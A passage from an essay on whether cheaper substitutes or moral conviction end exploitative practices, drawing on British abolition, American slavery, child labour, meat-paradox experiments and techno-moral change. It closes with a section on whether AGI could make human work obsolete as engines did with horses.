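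Historians have since rejected this claim. Marc Bloch objected that slavery had already declined in much of western Europe before the new harness spread. Jean Spruytte later built copies of ancient harnesses, and his horses pulled far heavier loads than Lefebvre des Noëttes had thought possible. Ancient farmers did most of their ploughing and heavy hauling with oxen, and many slaves did work that no horse could do, such as mining and cooking.

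### Was West Indian slavery in decline?

Britain outlawed its slave trade in 1807, and in 1833 Parliament voted to free nearly 800,000 people enslaved in its colonies. For more than a century most historians credited Christian campaigners such as Thomas Clarkson and William Wilberforce. Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, attacked that account in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944).

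Williams argued that the sugar colonies had lost their value to Britain. The first planters had fresh soil and a protected British market, but Britain then acquired more islands and sugar output rose. The American Revolution cut the planters off from their usual food supplies, and 15,000 enslaved people starved in Jamaica between 1780 and 1787. By the early nineteenth century the planters had poor soil and heavy debts, and British shoppers were paying extra for sugar to keep them in business. Williams admired the abolitionists' propaganda but thought that economics had decided the matter. "Overproduction in 1807 demanded abolition", he wrote, and he explained emancipation in 1833 the same way.

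Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977), whose title suggests that Britain committed economic suicide. He used the same kind of trade statistics as Williams and found that trade with the West Indies grew sharply after the early 1780s. The West Indies' share of British overseas trade peaked at 21% in 1803–07, just as Parliament abolished the slave trade. British ships carried 52% of the slaves taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar in 1805–06.

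The decline of Britain's sugar colonies came after Britain abolished the slave trade in 1807. In most sugar colonies more enslaved people died than were born, so planters depended on new captives from Africa. According to a review essay by the historian David Brion Davis in The New York Review of Books, the enslaved population fell by 25.3% in the newer British sugar colonies and by 10.8% in Jamaica between 1807 and 1834. By 1850 Britain's share of world sugar output had fallen to 15%, while rivals that still used slaves had expanded.

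The best later defence of Williams concerns sugar prices. Ryden (2003), in *Does Decline Make Sense?*, points out that both Williams and Drescher used London prices, which included the high cost of shipping in wartime. He instead collected prices from sales in Jamaica and adjusted them for inflation. Between 1795 and 1807 the real price fell by 10.5 shillings a hundredweight, more than 40%, so planters were in trouble even as their exports grew.

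That fall begins near a peak, because a slave revolt in Haiti had just removed the largest competitor and raised prices. Low prices also don't explain why planters would need a law, since a planter with too much sugar could buy fewer slaves. Most of the planters' allies in Parliament fought abolition. Some owners of old estates did have a reason to welcome a ban, since it would keep labour from their rivals in newly conquered colonies. So overproduction may have weakened the opposition in 1807, but it is a much less convincing explanation of why Parliament acted, and it does not show that another kind of labour had become cheaper.

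Events after emancipation suggest that slave labour was still the cheapest. Many freed people refused to work under plantation conditions, and the colonies brought in hundreds of thousands of indentured workers from India to replace them. *Slavery and British Industrialisation* reports a general consensus that Williams's arguments were "more provocative than persuasive". His broader idea that capitalism had something to do with abolition has held up better. David Eltis thinks that employers came to prefer workers who responded to wages and spent them. If he is right, industrial capitalism helped bring about abolition by changing people's values rather than by making planters lose money.

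### What the campaign cost Britain

After 1807 Britain also tried to stop other countries' slave trades. It stationed warships off Africa, paid or pressed governments to sign treaties, and in 1850 fought a short war with Brazil. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) estimates that the policy cost Britain about 1.8% of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867, and that Britain lost about 5,000 lives, most of them to disease.

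| Source of loss | Share of national income, yearly average |
|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| The slave trade, including goods sold to traders | 0.55% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24% |
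| Published total | 1.78% |

The eight lines add up to 1.95%, not the stated total of 1.78%. The difference equals the line for exports to West Africa, which Kaufmann and Pape may have left out of the total because it overlaps with goods sold to slave traders.

Most of the total is lost business. Ships and money that left the slave trade could earn something elsewhere, so the total is too high if it does not fully allow for that. But the costs in the first three lines, which the government paid, come to 0.22% of national income, sustained for sixty years. Rich countries gave about the same share in untied foreign aid between 1975 and 1996.

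French and American critics suspected that Britain was fighting the slave trade to gain control of the seas. Kaufmann and Pape found that Britain gained little from the campaign. Its African naval bases were thousands of miles from the main trade routes. Few Britons other than West Indian planters profited from denying slaves to Cuba and Brazil, and by then the planters had no political influence.

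Britons also knew that abolition would cost them money. In Sheffield, 769 cutlers signed a petition against the slave trade in 1789, although they said they expected to lose exports to Africa. In 1833 Parliament promised £20 million in compensation to slave owners and none to the people they had enslaved. Officials expected this to require a 4% rise in taxes for ten years.

### Why Britons paid

Abolition had wide public support in Britain. Petitions against the slave trade in 1791–92 carried about 390,000 signatures, equal to nearly a fifth of the country's adult men. In 1833 almost 1.5 million people signed petitions for emancipation, including 187,000 women who signed a single petition.

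Few of these people could vote, however, and Wilberforce could count on only about thirty committed members in the Commons. Kaufmann and Pape attribute the result to religion and party politics. The core of the movement was Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England, who believed God would punish the whole nation for slavery. They also saw the planters as part of the same corrupt establishment that barred Dissenters from universities and public offices. In 1807 Conservatives accepted a ban on the slave trade partly because it was the least threatening reform on offer. After 1832, when more men gained the vote, Dissenters were about a fifth of the electorate and often held the balance between two evenly matched parties.

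This is strong evidence for the moral account, although many abolitionists had little respect for African cultures. They accepted that Africans were God's children, but they were at least as worried about England's soul. They still voted to pay the costs year after year. A study by Gwee and Tan, described in Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), examined parliamentary votes on withdrawing the expensive patrols off Africa and found that members supported the patrols mainly for ideological reasons.

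As shoppers, Britons would pay only so much to oppose slavery. From 1835 to 1846, import duties kept foreign, slave-grown sugar expensive, which cost British consumers £5 million to £5.5 million a year. Over the whole period, this came to more than twice the compensation paid to slave owners. In the model of a buyer's choice, these duties were the term r, a legal cost added to the product of exploitation. In 1846 Parliament began to remove the difference in duties, and Britons were soon eating cheap sugar from Cuba and Brazil. Most accepted slave-grown sugar even though Britain had ended slavery in its own colonies and opposed other countries' slave trading.

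### Cotton and the profits of American slavery

Technology strengthened slavery in the United States. The type of cotton that grows across most of the South has sticky seeds, and a person could clean only about a pound a day by hand. In 1793 Eli Whitney built the cotton gin, which pulled the fibre through slots too narrow for the seeds. With a small gin, one worker could clean about fifty pounds a day.

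The cotton gin replaced the labour of cleaning cotton, but planting, weeding and picking still had to be done by hand. Cheap cleaning made it profitable to grow cotton on far more land. The American crop rose from a few thousand bales in 1790 to about four million in 1860, and the enslaved population rose from about 700,000 to almost four million. Over fifty years, slaveholders moved some 900,000 people from the eastern states to the new cotton lands. Railways increased the use of horses in a similar way.

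Slavery was still profitable for slaveholders in 1860. The price of a young field worker in New Orleans had risen from about $1,100 in 1850 to about $1,800. Buyers would not have paid that much if they had expected slavery to die out. In *Time on the Cross* (1974), Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman estimated that money spent on slaves earned about 10% a year, as much as other good investments. They also calculated that southern slave farming produced about 35% more than northern family farming from the same land, labour and capital.

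Herbert Gutman and others showed that Fogel and Engerman's *Time on the Cross* understated whippings and the breaking up of families. Gavin Wright argued that its efficiency figure depended heavily on an unusually good cotton year, and that world demand for cotton was about to grow more slowly. Wright's objections matter for what would have happened after 1860, but most of the critics accepted that slavery was profitable at the time. Slavery could also adapt to new technology, as Cuban planters showed by using slaves in steam-powered sugar mills.

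Slavery ended in the United States because of a war, which began when southern states left the Union to protect slavery. Machines might not have made slaves unnecessary until the 1940s, when manufacturers first sold mechanical cotton pickers in large numbers. Higher wages, falling cotton prices or foreign pressure could have ended slavery sooner, but none had done so by 1860.

### Resistance by enslaved people

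Both accounts leave out the actions of enslaved people. In 1791 people enslaved in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, the world's largest sugar exporter, began a revolt that ended slavery there and created the state of Haiti in 1804. But sugar prices rose after the revolt, which encouraged planters elsewhere to buy more slaves.

Up to 60,000 people in Jamaica joined an uprising that began at Christmas 1831. Troops crushed it, and courts had more than 300 people executed. The cruel reprisals, which included attacks on missionaries and their chapels, outraged the Dissenters. In 1832 the abolitionist Thomas Buxton warned the House of Commons that the colonies faced civil war unless slavery ended, and Parliament passed the emancipation act the next year. So the revolt made slavery look more dangerous and more wrong.

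In the United States, enslaved people who escaped to the North forced northerners to choose between helping them and helping the slave catchers. During the Civil War, about half a million enslaved people fled to Union lines, which deprived the South of workers and made it hard for the Union to fight the war without deciding what to do about slavery. About 180,000 Black men served in the Union army. In Brazil, so many enslaved people left plantations in 1887 and 1888 that many owners had already lost their workers when the government abolished slavery.

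Formerly enslaved people also testified against slavery from experience. Olaudah Equiano's account of his capture and sale, published in London in 1789, sold widely and supported the case for abolition. Resistance fits the moral explanation when it persuaded others and the obsolescence explanation when it made slavery more expensive, but in both cases the pressure came from the people being exploited.

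### Child labour

Child labour fits the obsolescence account better. In the United States, the share of children aged 10 to 13 in paid work fell from about 16% in 1880 to about 3% in 1930, and the share of those aged 14 and 15 fell from about 37% to 11%. According to the economic historian Whaples, twenty-four states had set minimum ages for factory work by 1900, and seventeen more had done so by 1910.

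Moehling (1999), in *State Child Labor Laws and the Decline of Child Labor*, tested whether minimum-age laws caused the decline in child labour. She compared children of 13, whom a minimum age of 14 kept out of factories, with children of 14, whom it did not. If such a law worked, the gap between the two groups' declines in employment should have been larger in states with the law than in states without it. Suppose that in a state with the law, the share at work fell by 4 points among 13-year-olds and 2 points among 14-year-olds. If the same happened in states without the law, the extra 2-point fall can't be attributed to it. Moehling found that the laws contributed very little, if anything, to the decline.

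Moehling's method could understate the laws' effect if, for instance, employers also stopped hiring 14-year-olds to avoid trouble with inspectors. It could also overstate the effect, because parents had a reason to hide illegal work from the census. Kaushik Basu replied that she had shown only that states enforced their laws badly. Many had too few inspectors, and parents lied about their children's ages. Sonja Fagernäs supports him, finding less underage work in states that also required births to be registered, which made lying harder. Marco Manacorda found that the laws reduced underage work between 1910 and 1920. These findings fit with Moehling's if good enforcement came late, after much of the fall in child labour had happened.

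The same dispute arises over the British evidence. *Quotation of the Day* (2024), a post on the generally pro-market blog Cafe Hayek, quotes Carolyn Tuttle and Simone Wegge, who date the peak of child employment to the 1830s and the first enforceable law to 1847. But Parliament had already banned children under nine from most textile mills in 1833 and appointed four inspectors. Clark Nardinelli concludes in his study of the British laws that at most they sped up a change that had already begun, as mill owners replaced children with women and better machines.

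Technology had drawn many of those children into the mills. Early spinning machines needed small, cheap workers to tie broken threads, much as the gin increased demand for cotton pickers. Later machines needed fewer children and more skilled adults. Adult wages also rose, so families depended less on children's earnings and gained more from sending them to school.

Economic change can also help a law to pass. *The Macroeconomics of Child Labor Regulation* (Doepke and Zilibotti, 2005) presents a mathematical model which assumes that adult workers want to ban child labour because children compete with them for jobs, unless their own children earn much of the family's income. In the model, when new technology makes skills more valuable, parents have fewer children and educate them, and more workers then favour a ban. This resembles the argument that substitutes for sperm oil made it easier for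 governments to protect whales. Moral opinion still mattered for families' choices. The sociologist Viviana Zelizer describes how Americans came to think it shameful to value a child for its earnings.

Child labour continues where families are still poor. The International Labour Organization and UNICEF estimated that 138 million children were in child labour in 2024, most of them in farming. Every ILO member state has ratified its treaty against the worst forms of child labour. Disapproval and laws have not been enough to end it in these places, as the obsolescence account would predict.

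### What carries over to animals

The abolition of slavery shows that people can end a profitable practice without a cheaper substitute, so it is wrong to assume, as Friedrich sometimes seems to, that only a better product can do it. But ordinary buyers gave up less when slavery ended than they would if meat did. Britons paid more for sugar but could keep eating it, because free workers could still cut cane, whereas nobody can get beef from a steer without killing it.

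The nearest equivalent to abolition is a ban on cages or crates, which leaves eggs and pork on sale at a higher price. Cultivated meat could be the equivalent of free-grown sugar, because it would offer buyers roughly the same food without the killing. British experience suggests that voters might accept a law favouring cultivated meat before it is as cheap as conventional meat, but that they would tire of paying more and some producers would move abroad.

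Abolition also threatened the interests of fewer people than ending animal use would. Most Britons owned no slaves, and the planters and their allies had only about 20 to 36 reliable votes in the Commons around 1800. Today most voters eat meat every week, and farmers have more influence than the planters did, as the bans on cultivated meat show.

The largest difference is that animals cannot organise. A pig may fight the person handling it, but it cannot plan a revolt, sign a petition or testify in court. All the pressure for change has to come from people, who may lose interest or misjudge what the animals want. Freed people could also defend their freedom. White southerners took the vote and many other rights from Black Americans after 1877, and Black Americans fought for decades to win them back. If people began to farm a species again, the animals could not campaign to stop it.

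Campaigners can take some encouragement from the abolitionists' motives. British Dissenters were willing to bear a heavy cost to end slavery partly because they thought it was ruining their own country, so they did not have to see Africans as their equals in every way. People who do not think chickens have rights might oppose factory farms because of pollution, disease or the treatment of slaughterhouse workers. But laws based on such reasons would protect animals only while those reasons applied, so a farm that was clean and safe for its workers could still keep its hens in cages.

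Like animals, working children had no vote and little power to resist. Some did strike, including New York's newspaper boys in 1899, but mostly adults spoke for them. Unlike farm animals, children were usually protected by parents who loved them whether or not they earned money. As wages rose, parents had fewer children but supported those they had and sent them to school, whereas farmers who no longer needed horses stopped breeding them and sold many of the rest for slaughter.

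## Does ending a use change how people regard the animals?

Even after people stop using animals, the animals depend on what people think of them, because they cannot defend themselves as freed people did. Friedrich expects people to take animals' interests more seriously once they no longer share in the killing. His critics expect people to switch products and keep their old opinion of animals. Psychologists have found that people credit an animal with less of a mind when they are about to eat it, which gives Friedrich some support. But these experiments lasted at most an hour or two, and they do not show that people's opinion of the animal recovers once they stop eating it.

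### The meat paradox

Many people love animals and also love eating them, a conflict that psychologists call the meat paradox. Bratanova (2011) illustrates it with the United States, where over a third of households had a dog, a third had a cat, and owners spent $43 billion a year on their pets, while the country slaughtered nine billion land animals a year for meat.

Cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own beliefs, may explain how people who dislike harming animals can still eat beef. They could relieve the discomfort by giving up beef, but it is easier to decide that cows do not feel or understand very much.

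*The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status* (Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian, 2010) describes an early test in which people ate dried beef or dried nuts and then answered questions about animals. Those who had eaten beef felt less obliged to show concern for animals in general and gave a cow a lower moral status. Eating beef also reduced how much they thought the cow could suffer, but only indirectly.

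Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues followed this with three studies of students at an Australian university, published in *Don't Mind Meat?* (2012). In the first, 63 meat eaters rated 32 animals, from gorillas to houseflies, on ten mental capacities such as pain, fear and memory. The scale ran from 1 (definitely lacks it) to 7 (definitely has it). People were more willing to eat the animals they credited with less mental capacity, with a correlation of −0.42 across the animals. This result alone could mean that people choose to eat animals they already think have simple minds.

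The second study tested the opposite direction. Sixty-six meat eaters saw pictures of a cow and a sheep in a field. The text under one picture described the animal moving to other paddocks and eating grass, and the text under the other described it going to an abattoir and then to supermarkets as meat. On average, people rated the mental capacities of the grazing animal at 4.30 and those of the animal going to slaughter at 4.08.

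The third study was the most realistic. Students rated a cow or a sheep, did an unrelated task for about 20 minutes, and then agreed to take part in a tasting study in which they might have to eat meat. They all wrote an essay on how beef or lamb gets from the farm to the shop. Half expected to taste the meat they were writing about, and the other half expected to taste apples. The experimenter put roast meat and apples on the table, and the students rated the other animal while the experimenter fetched cutlery.

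| Group | First rating | Second rating | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected to eat meat | 4.31 | 4.03 | −0.28 |
| Expected to eat apples | 4.40 | 4.38 | −0.02 |

Both groups had just described slaughter, or at least the stages around it, so thinking about meat production cannot explain the difference. Students who lowered their ratings more tended to report a better mood, as the dissonance explanation predicts, but the correlation was weak (−0.19). The two groups' average moods did not differ significantly.

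### How far the experiments reach

Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, repeated the first two studies with 959 meat eaters recruited online. They published their plan before collecting data, so they could not adjust the analysis to get the result they wanted.

| Result | Bastian and colleagues | Jacobs and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
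| Correlation of mind with willingness to eat the animal | −0.42 | −0.45 |
| Correlation of mind with feeling bad about eating it | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Correlation of mind with thinking it wrong to eat it | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Mind rating of the animal going to pasture | 4.30 | 4.81 |
| Mind rating of the animal going to slaughter | 4.08 | 4.66 |

The findings held up in the replication, although the gap between the two farm animals shrank from 0.22 to 0.15 of a point. In both the original and the replication, the animal going to slaughter always came second, so some of the drop could come from rating a second animal. The apple group in the third study is a partial check on this, because their ratings hardly changed between the first animal and the second. Jacobs's team did not try to repeat that third study, which best tests the effect of expecting to eat meat.

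Jacobs and colleagues also compared people instead of animals, which matters more for Friedrich's prediction. People who saw more mind in animals generally were hardly less willing to eat them (a correlation of −0.06), though they were somewhat more likely to think eating them was wrong (0.24). So a person can come to see more mind in animals, and even feel worse about eating them, while eating almost as many.

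Earlier studies with different designs had mixed results. Ruby and Heine found that people were more disgusted at eating animals they considered intelligent. Possidónio and colleagues, who asked mostly about mammals and birds, found no link between how much mind people thought an animal had and how edible they considered it. The pattern may therefore depend on including animals such as prawns and snails, which most people think have little mind.

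Bastian and colleagues acknowledge that many meat eaters feel no conflict over an ordinary steak. They suggest that years of small adjustments may lead people to see some animals as food, so that they no longer need to justify eating them. Butchers and farmers may hold this view more firmly. If Bastian and colleagues are right, this lasting view would matter far more than a quarter-point drop before a meal, but how it forms and whether it fades are hard to study in a laboratory.

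The apple group's results also show the limit of the evidence for Friedrich. These students did not expect to eat meat, and their opinion of the animal stayed the same rather than improving. They were all still meat eaters, so the study cannot show what happens to people who have stopped eating meat.

An experiment by Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian raises a problem specific to cultivated meat. People read about an unfamiliar animal in a distant country. Those who learned that local people regarded it as food thought it less able to suffer, whether or not anyone had killed it. If classing an animal as food is enough to lower people's regard for it, people who switch to cultivated chicken could still have a low opinion of chickens, because chicken would still be food. If the low opinion instead comes from the need to excuse killing, it should weaken when the killing stops. Researchers could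 test this by asking people what they think of chickens before and after several months in which the only chicken they eat is cultivated.

### How technology changes moral beliefs

Techno-moral change is change in moral belief or practice to which a technology contributes. In *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, Hopster, Arora and colleagues (2022) examine how this happens in four cases, one of which is meat. They do not claim that technology determines what people believe, and they leave open whether the changes were improvements.

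Their first case is duelling in Britain. Aristocrats had fought with swords, which took years of training. In the eighteenth century duellists increasingly used pistols, which required less skill, so merchants and tradesmen could take part. Hopster and colleagues suggest that duelling then stopped working as a sign of gentlemanly honour, and people came to find it vulgar and ridiculous. The historian Robert Shoemaker disagrees, because most of the London duellists he counted were still gentlemen. If Hopster and colleagues are right, a technology can end a practice by making it useless to the people who valued it, even after moral arguments against it have long failed.

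The contraceptive pill is a clearer case. It became available in the early 1960s and let people have sex with little risk of pregnancy. In the early 1970s, 29% of Americans thought sex before marriage was "not wrong at all", and by the 2010s 55% did. Many other things changed too, including women's work and incomes. Campaigners had also helped pay for research on the pill because they already wanted sexual morality to change. Similarly, people who objected to slaughter founded several of the companies that make meat substitutes.

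The plough had a much slower effect. Ploughing takes upper-body strength and fits badly with childcare, so men did most of the farming in societies that used ploughs, while women worked at home. Where people farmed with hoes and digging sticks, men and women shared the work more evenly. Descendants of plough farmers still hold less equal views of men's and women's roles, and fewer of the women among them do paid work or sit in parliament, even after researchers allow for income, religion and other differences. The effect is small but holds up under many checks.

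Hopster and colleagues describe the plough as creating a moral niche, an environment where some norms survive more easily than others. This case suggests that beliefs don't always follow technology quickly, because the norms have outlasted the work that produced them. People have farmed animals for thousands of years and have built property law, religious festivals and family recipes around the practice. By the same reasoning, the view that animals exist for human use could persist long after slaughterhouses close.

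Their other main idea is the moral payoff mechanism. People sometimes think a practice is wrong but continue because stopping would be too expensive or unpleasant. A technology that makes stopping cheaper or easier lets them act on a belief they already hold. In the model of one buyer's choice, m is already above zero, and the buyer switches when the substitute's price (Ps) or the loss they feel from switching (q) falls far enough.

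A technology can also change the belief itself. People who see no alternative to a practice may never ask whether it is wrong, or may regard it as natural and inevitable. When an alternative appears, they may reconsider the practice. In the model, m then rises after Ps or q falls, as Friedrich expects.

Philosophers have sorted the ways technology affects morality into six mechanisms. Technology can add options, make decisions easier or harder, enable new relationships, change what people expect of each other within a relationship, shift the balance of power, and change what people perceive. Cultivated meat would mostly work through the first two. Video cameras already work through the last two, because activists use them to show the public what happens on farms. Farms also use cameras to watch for intruders.

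A new option can also remove an excuse. Mobile phones, for example, made being unreachable away from home a choice that people may have to defend. Cheap cultivated meat could do the same for eating slaughtered animals. A host who serves ordinary chicken can now say that the alternatives are expensive or taste bad. If neither were true, the host would have to say that the animal's life did not matter enough to choose cultivated chicken instead.

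### What Hopster and colleagues claim about cultivated meat

Hopster and colleagues describe changing attitudes to farm animals as a moral revolution that may still be under way. They note that concern for animals has grown since the seventeenth century, and that by 2015 nearly a third of Americans said animals should have the same rights as people. But meat production and consumption in Europe and North America have risen since the 1960s. Technology contributed to both trends. Vitamins, antibiotics and vaccines made factory farming possible and helped hide animals from public view.

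Hopster and colleagues make a two-part claim about cultivated meat, and the first part is about conduct. Many people keep eating meat because they find the taste and texture of plant-based food unsatisfying. Meat grown from cells could satisfy them, and Hopster and colleagues write that its availability would make a shift away from slaughtered meat "more likely" but not inevitable.

They are more cautious about the second part, which concerns belief. They say a good alternative "might contribute" to conditions in which people see animal suffering as something they can and should end, instead of as natural and indispensable. They think firm predictions may be premature, and they put no probability on either change.

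They support both parts with an argument about slavery by the philosopher Nigel Pleasants. He argues that moral criticism becomes much more effective when people can point to a workable alternative that would not leave them much worse off. He thinks wage labour was that alternative to slavery. The West Indian evidence fits this only in part. Planters did become worse off, but most British voters were not planters.

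The experiments with burgers at equal prices weaken the first part of the claim for plant-based products, since most people kept choosing beef.

Hopster and colleagues also expect change to come fastest when campaigners publicise the alternative and make the moral argument at the same time. Friedrich wants to leave ethics out of the sales pitch. That may help sell the product, but if Hopster and colleagues are right, it makes people who switch less likely to change their beliefs as well.

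Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel point out in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* that moral routines can also change without upheaval. They imagine a society in which the contraceptive pill arrives and people go from urging chastity one year to celebrating reproductive autonomy the next, simply by adjusting to new habits and ways of talking. People might switch to cultivated chicken just as calmly. Without a debate, they might never have to decide whether killing chickens had been wrong.

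### The case that a substitute leaves the belief intact

John Sanbonmatsu, a philosopher at Worcester Polytechnic Institute who opposes all animal farming, regards a switch to substitutes as a failure if people's moral beliefs stay the same. He argues in *The Omnivore's Deception* (2025) that killing animals for food is a grave wrong, however well farmers treat them beforehand. He thinks promoters of cultivated meat concede that people are right to want meat, and that they treat an injustice as an engineering problem. In his view, buyers then change products but still believe that humans may do what they like with other animals.

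Gary Francione, a legal scholar at Rutgers University, argues in *Introduction to Animal Rights* (2000) that most people already believe it is wrong to make animals suffer unnecessarily, and that by this standard they should stop eating them. He considers eating animals unnecessary because people can live well on plants and eat meat mainly for pleasure, habit and convenience. He thinks people continue because the law treats animals as property, and when an owner's interest conflicts with an animal's, the owner nearly always wins.

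On Francione's account, substitutes solve the wrong problem, because a cheaper alternative to chicken does not change a chicken's legal status or give anyone a reason to respect it. He would also reject the term m in the model, because it treats an animal's life as something a buyer may give up for a low enough price. He wants people to become vegan because they accept that animals have a right not to be property, and he regards that belief as the only stable basis for ending their use.

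The person-level result from Jacobs and colleagues is awkward for both sides. Many people already hold the belief Francione starts from, and many see considerable mind in animals, but they still eat meat. Francione can reply that they have never followed their belief to its conclusion. Friedrich can reply that campaigns have tried for decades to make them do so, and vegetarians and vegans are still a small minority.

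### Uses that can come back

People who gave up an animal use only because something else was cheaper have no reason not to resume it when prices change. Oxen, one of Friedrich's examples of an obsolete animal, came back in Cuba. The country had relied on Soviet tractors, fuel and spare parts, which largely stopped arriving after 1990. The government trained new ox drivers, and the number of working oxen roughly doubled within the decade. Cubans had never decided that ploughing with oxen was wrong, so they had no moral objection to overcome.

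Food uses can return in the same way. When beef prices soared in 1973, some American butchers sold horsemeat as a cheap alternative, although most Americans disliked the idea.

The model shows how much various changes would protect against buyers returning to the animal version. Suppose the animal version still costs 5 and a buyer has switched to a substitute. The buyer goes back when the substitute's price rises above Pa + m + r − q.

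| What changed while the buyer used the substitute | q | m | r | Buyer goes back when the substitute costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| The buyer got used to its taste | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 5.50 |
| The buyer came to care more about the animal | 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Legislators taxed the animal version | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| The buyer got used to it and came to care more | 0.50 | 3 | 0 | 7.50 |

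In the first case, the buyer goes back to meat even if the substitute costs the same or slightly less. Habit alone gives some protection against this, so Sanbonmatsu and Francione overstate their case if they think a use that ended without moral change could always easily return. A family that has eaten cultivated chicken for twenty years might find meat from a slaughtered bird strange. But if buyers had also come to care about chickens, the substitute's price would have to rise much more before they went back.

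The critics also need to explain why uses that people gave up for moral reasons come back. Campaigns against fur hurt American sales around 1990, but world production of mink pelts reached a record in the mid-2010s, largely because of demand from Chinese buyers, whom the campaigns had hardly reached. Moral objections reduce demand only among the people who hold them, so a new market can appear elsewhere.

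### Habits, laws and losers

Defenders of substitution have two replies to the claim that beliefs stay the same. One is that habits shape beliefs. If people think less of cows partly because they eat them, they have one less motive to do so once they stop. This follows from the dissonance explanation, but there is little direct evidence for it, and the existing evidence suggests that the reason for stopping matters. Bastian and colleagues cite research showing that people who became vegetarian for moral reasons find meat more disgusting than people who did so for their health.

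The other reply is that legislators can more easily protect an animal when few people would lose by it. Parliament banned fur farming in England and Wales in 2000, when only about a dozen mink farms were left there. The government justified the ban on grounds of public morality and offered the farmers compensation. Parliament would probably not have used that argument against an industry that fed most voters. Shops could still sell imported fur, so the law protected only animals on farms in those two countries.

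The same sequence is clearer in American research on chimpanzees. In 2011 an expert committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, concluded that scientists no longer needed chimpanzees for most biomedical research. In 2013 the NIH decided to retire most of its chimpanzees and keep up to 50 in reserve. By 2015 hardly anyone had asked to use the reserve, and the agency retired those animals too. Campaigners had objected to the experiments for decades, and policy changed once researchers had other methods.

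Francione's side can point out that the protection covered only chimpanzees. Laboratories continued to use tens of thousands of monkeys, which scientists did not think they could adequately replace. If people protect each species only when they no longer need it, their respect for animals has not grown much. Defenders of substitution can accept this and still prefer the result, since a retired chimpanzee is better off whatever the officials believed. Legal protection can also outlast the conditions that made it easy to pass, because anyone who wanted to resume the experiments would have to get the decision reversed in public.

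### Attitudes before and after a use declined

The best test of Friedrich's prediction would be repeated surveys that began while people still used an animal and continued after they stopped. The available evidence is much less complete. Polls on animal testing show that disapproval can grow while laboratories still use millions of animals, so attitudes can change before a use ends.

Australian whaling offers a before-and-after case, though without good polling. The country's last whaling station, at Albany in Western Australia, closed in 1978 as its market shrank, a year after protesters campaigned there. A government inquiry then recommended a permanent ban, and Parliament passed the Whale Protection Act in 1980. Australia, which had sold sperm oil until 1978, became one of the most determined opponents of whaling and treated it as a wrong that other countries should stop. It sued Japan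 over Antarctic whaling in 2010 and won in 2014.

A survey by Milton Freeman and Stephen Kellert in the early 1990s fits this history. It covered six countries and found stronger opposition to whaling in Australia, England and Germany than in Norway and Japan, which both had whaling communities. Giving up whaling may have made people more protective of whales, or countries with stronger objections may have given it up sooner. A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

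Australians' concern for whales did not spread to every wild animal. Jacobs and colleagues noticed that the Australian students in Bastian's study seemed to rate kangaroos as more edible than the American participants did. Australia still allows hunters to shoot kangaroos for meat and leather.

Americans' regard for horses has been similarly selective. In 1998, decades after tractors had replaced working horses, about 60% of California voters supported a ban on slaughtering horses for people to eat. Few Californians ate horsemeat, so the ban required them to give up almost nothing, and the state's racetracks, which many of them enjoyed, stayed open.

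## Could AGI make human work obsolete, as engines did with horses?

Tractors made most farm horses unnecessary within a few decades, although farmers thought no less of the animals. Some economists expect something similar to happen to human workers if companies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Most of them also assume that AGI could do physical work by controlling robots.

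### Leontief's horses

The Nobel-winning economist Wassily Leontief made the comparison famous. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), he observed that the harvest per horse rose as tractors replaced horses, because harvests stayed constant while the number of horses fell. Suppose a district harvests 1,000 tonnes a year with 100 horses, and later harvests the same amount with 20 horses and some tractors. The harvest per horse has risen from 10 tonnes to 50, although no horse works any better and farmers may be about to sell the last 20. Rising output per worker therefore does not show that workers' jobs are safe.

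In the early 1980s Leontief compared human workers to horses. Fabius Maximus (2015) quotes his claim that a machine can in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions, so the role of humans in production "is bound to diminish" as that of horses did. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) quotes his observation that computers were already taking over office work, starting with the simplest tasks. He also worried that each recession seemed to leave more Americans out of work than the last. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, unemployment passed 10% in 1982 but has generally stayed well below that since, and median real wages have not fallen.

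Acemoglu and Restrepo, in *The race between machines and humans*, explain why Leontief's forecast failed. Machines took over old tasks, but new, more complex tasks kept appearing, and people were better suited to them than machines. Horses had no such tasks to move to. This explains the past well, but an AGI could presumably learn the new tasks too.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom returned to horses in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014). Carriages and ploughs made horses more productive before cars and tractors replaced them, and he thought computers might likewise help workers for a long time before replacing them. In "Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2015), Brynjolfsson and McAfee pointed out that an economist in 1900 could have cited sixty years of growing horse numbers as proof that technology never threatens horses. Two centuries of rising wages may be equally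 poor evidence about AGI. But Brynjolfsson and McAfee concluded that people differ from horses in ways Leontief had missed, and most of those differences are political.

### Comparative advantage and the price of food

Economists who expect people to keep their jobs often appeal to comparative advantage, a principle David Ricardo set out in 1817. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other work to do it than someone else would. Even a person who is worse than everyone else at everything has a comparative advantage in something.

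In a hypothetical example, a machine that costs $50 a day to run can write 1,000 letters or draw 1,000 plans a day, while a person can write 10 letters or draw 2 plans.

| | Letters a day | Plans a day | Plans given up for each letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Person | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |

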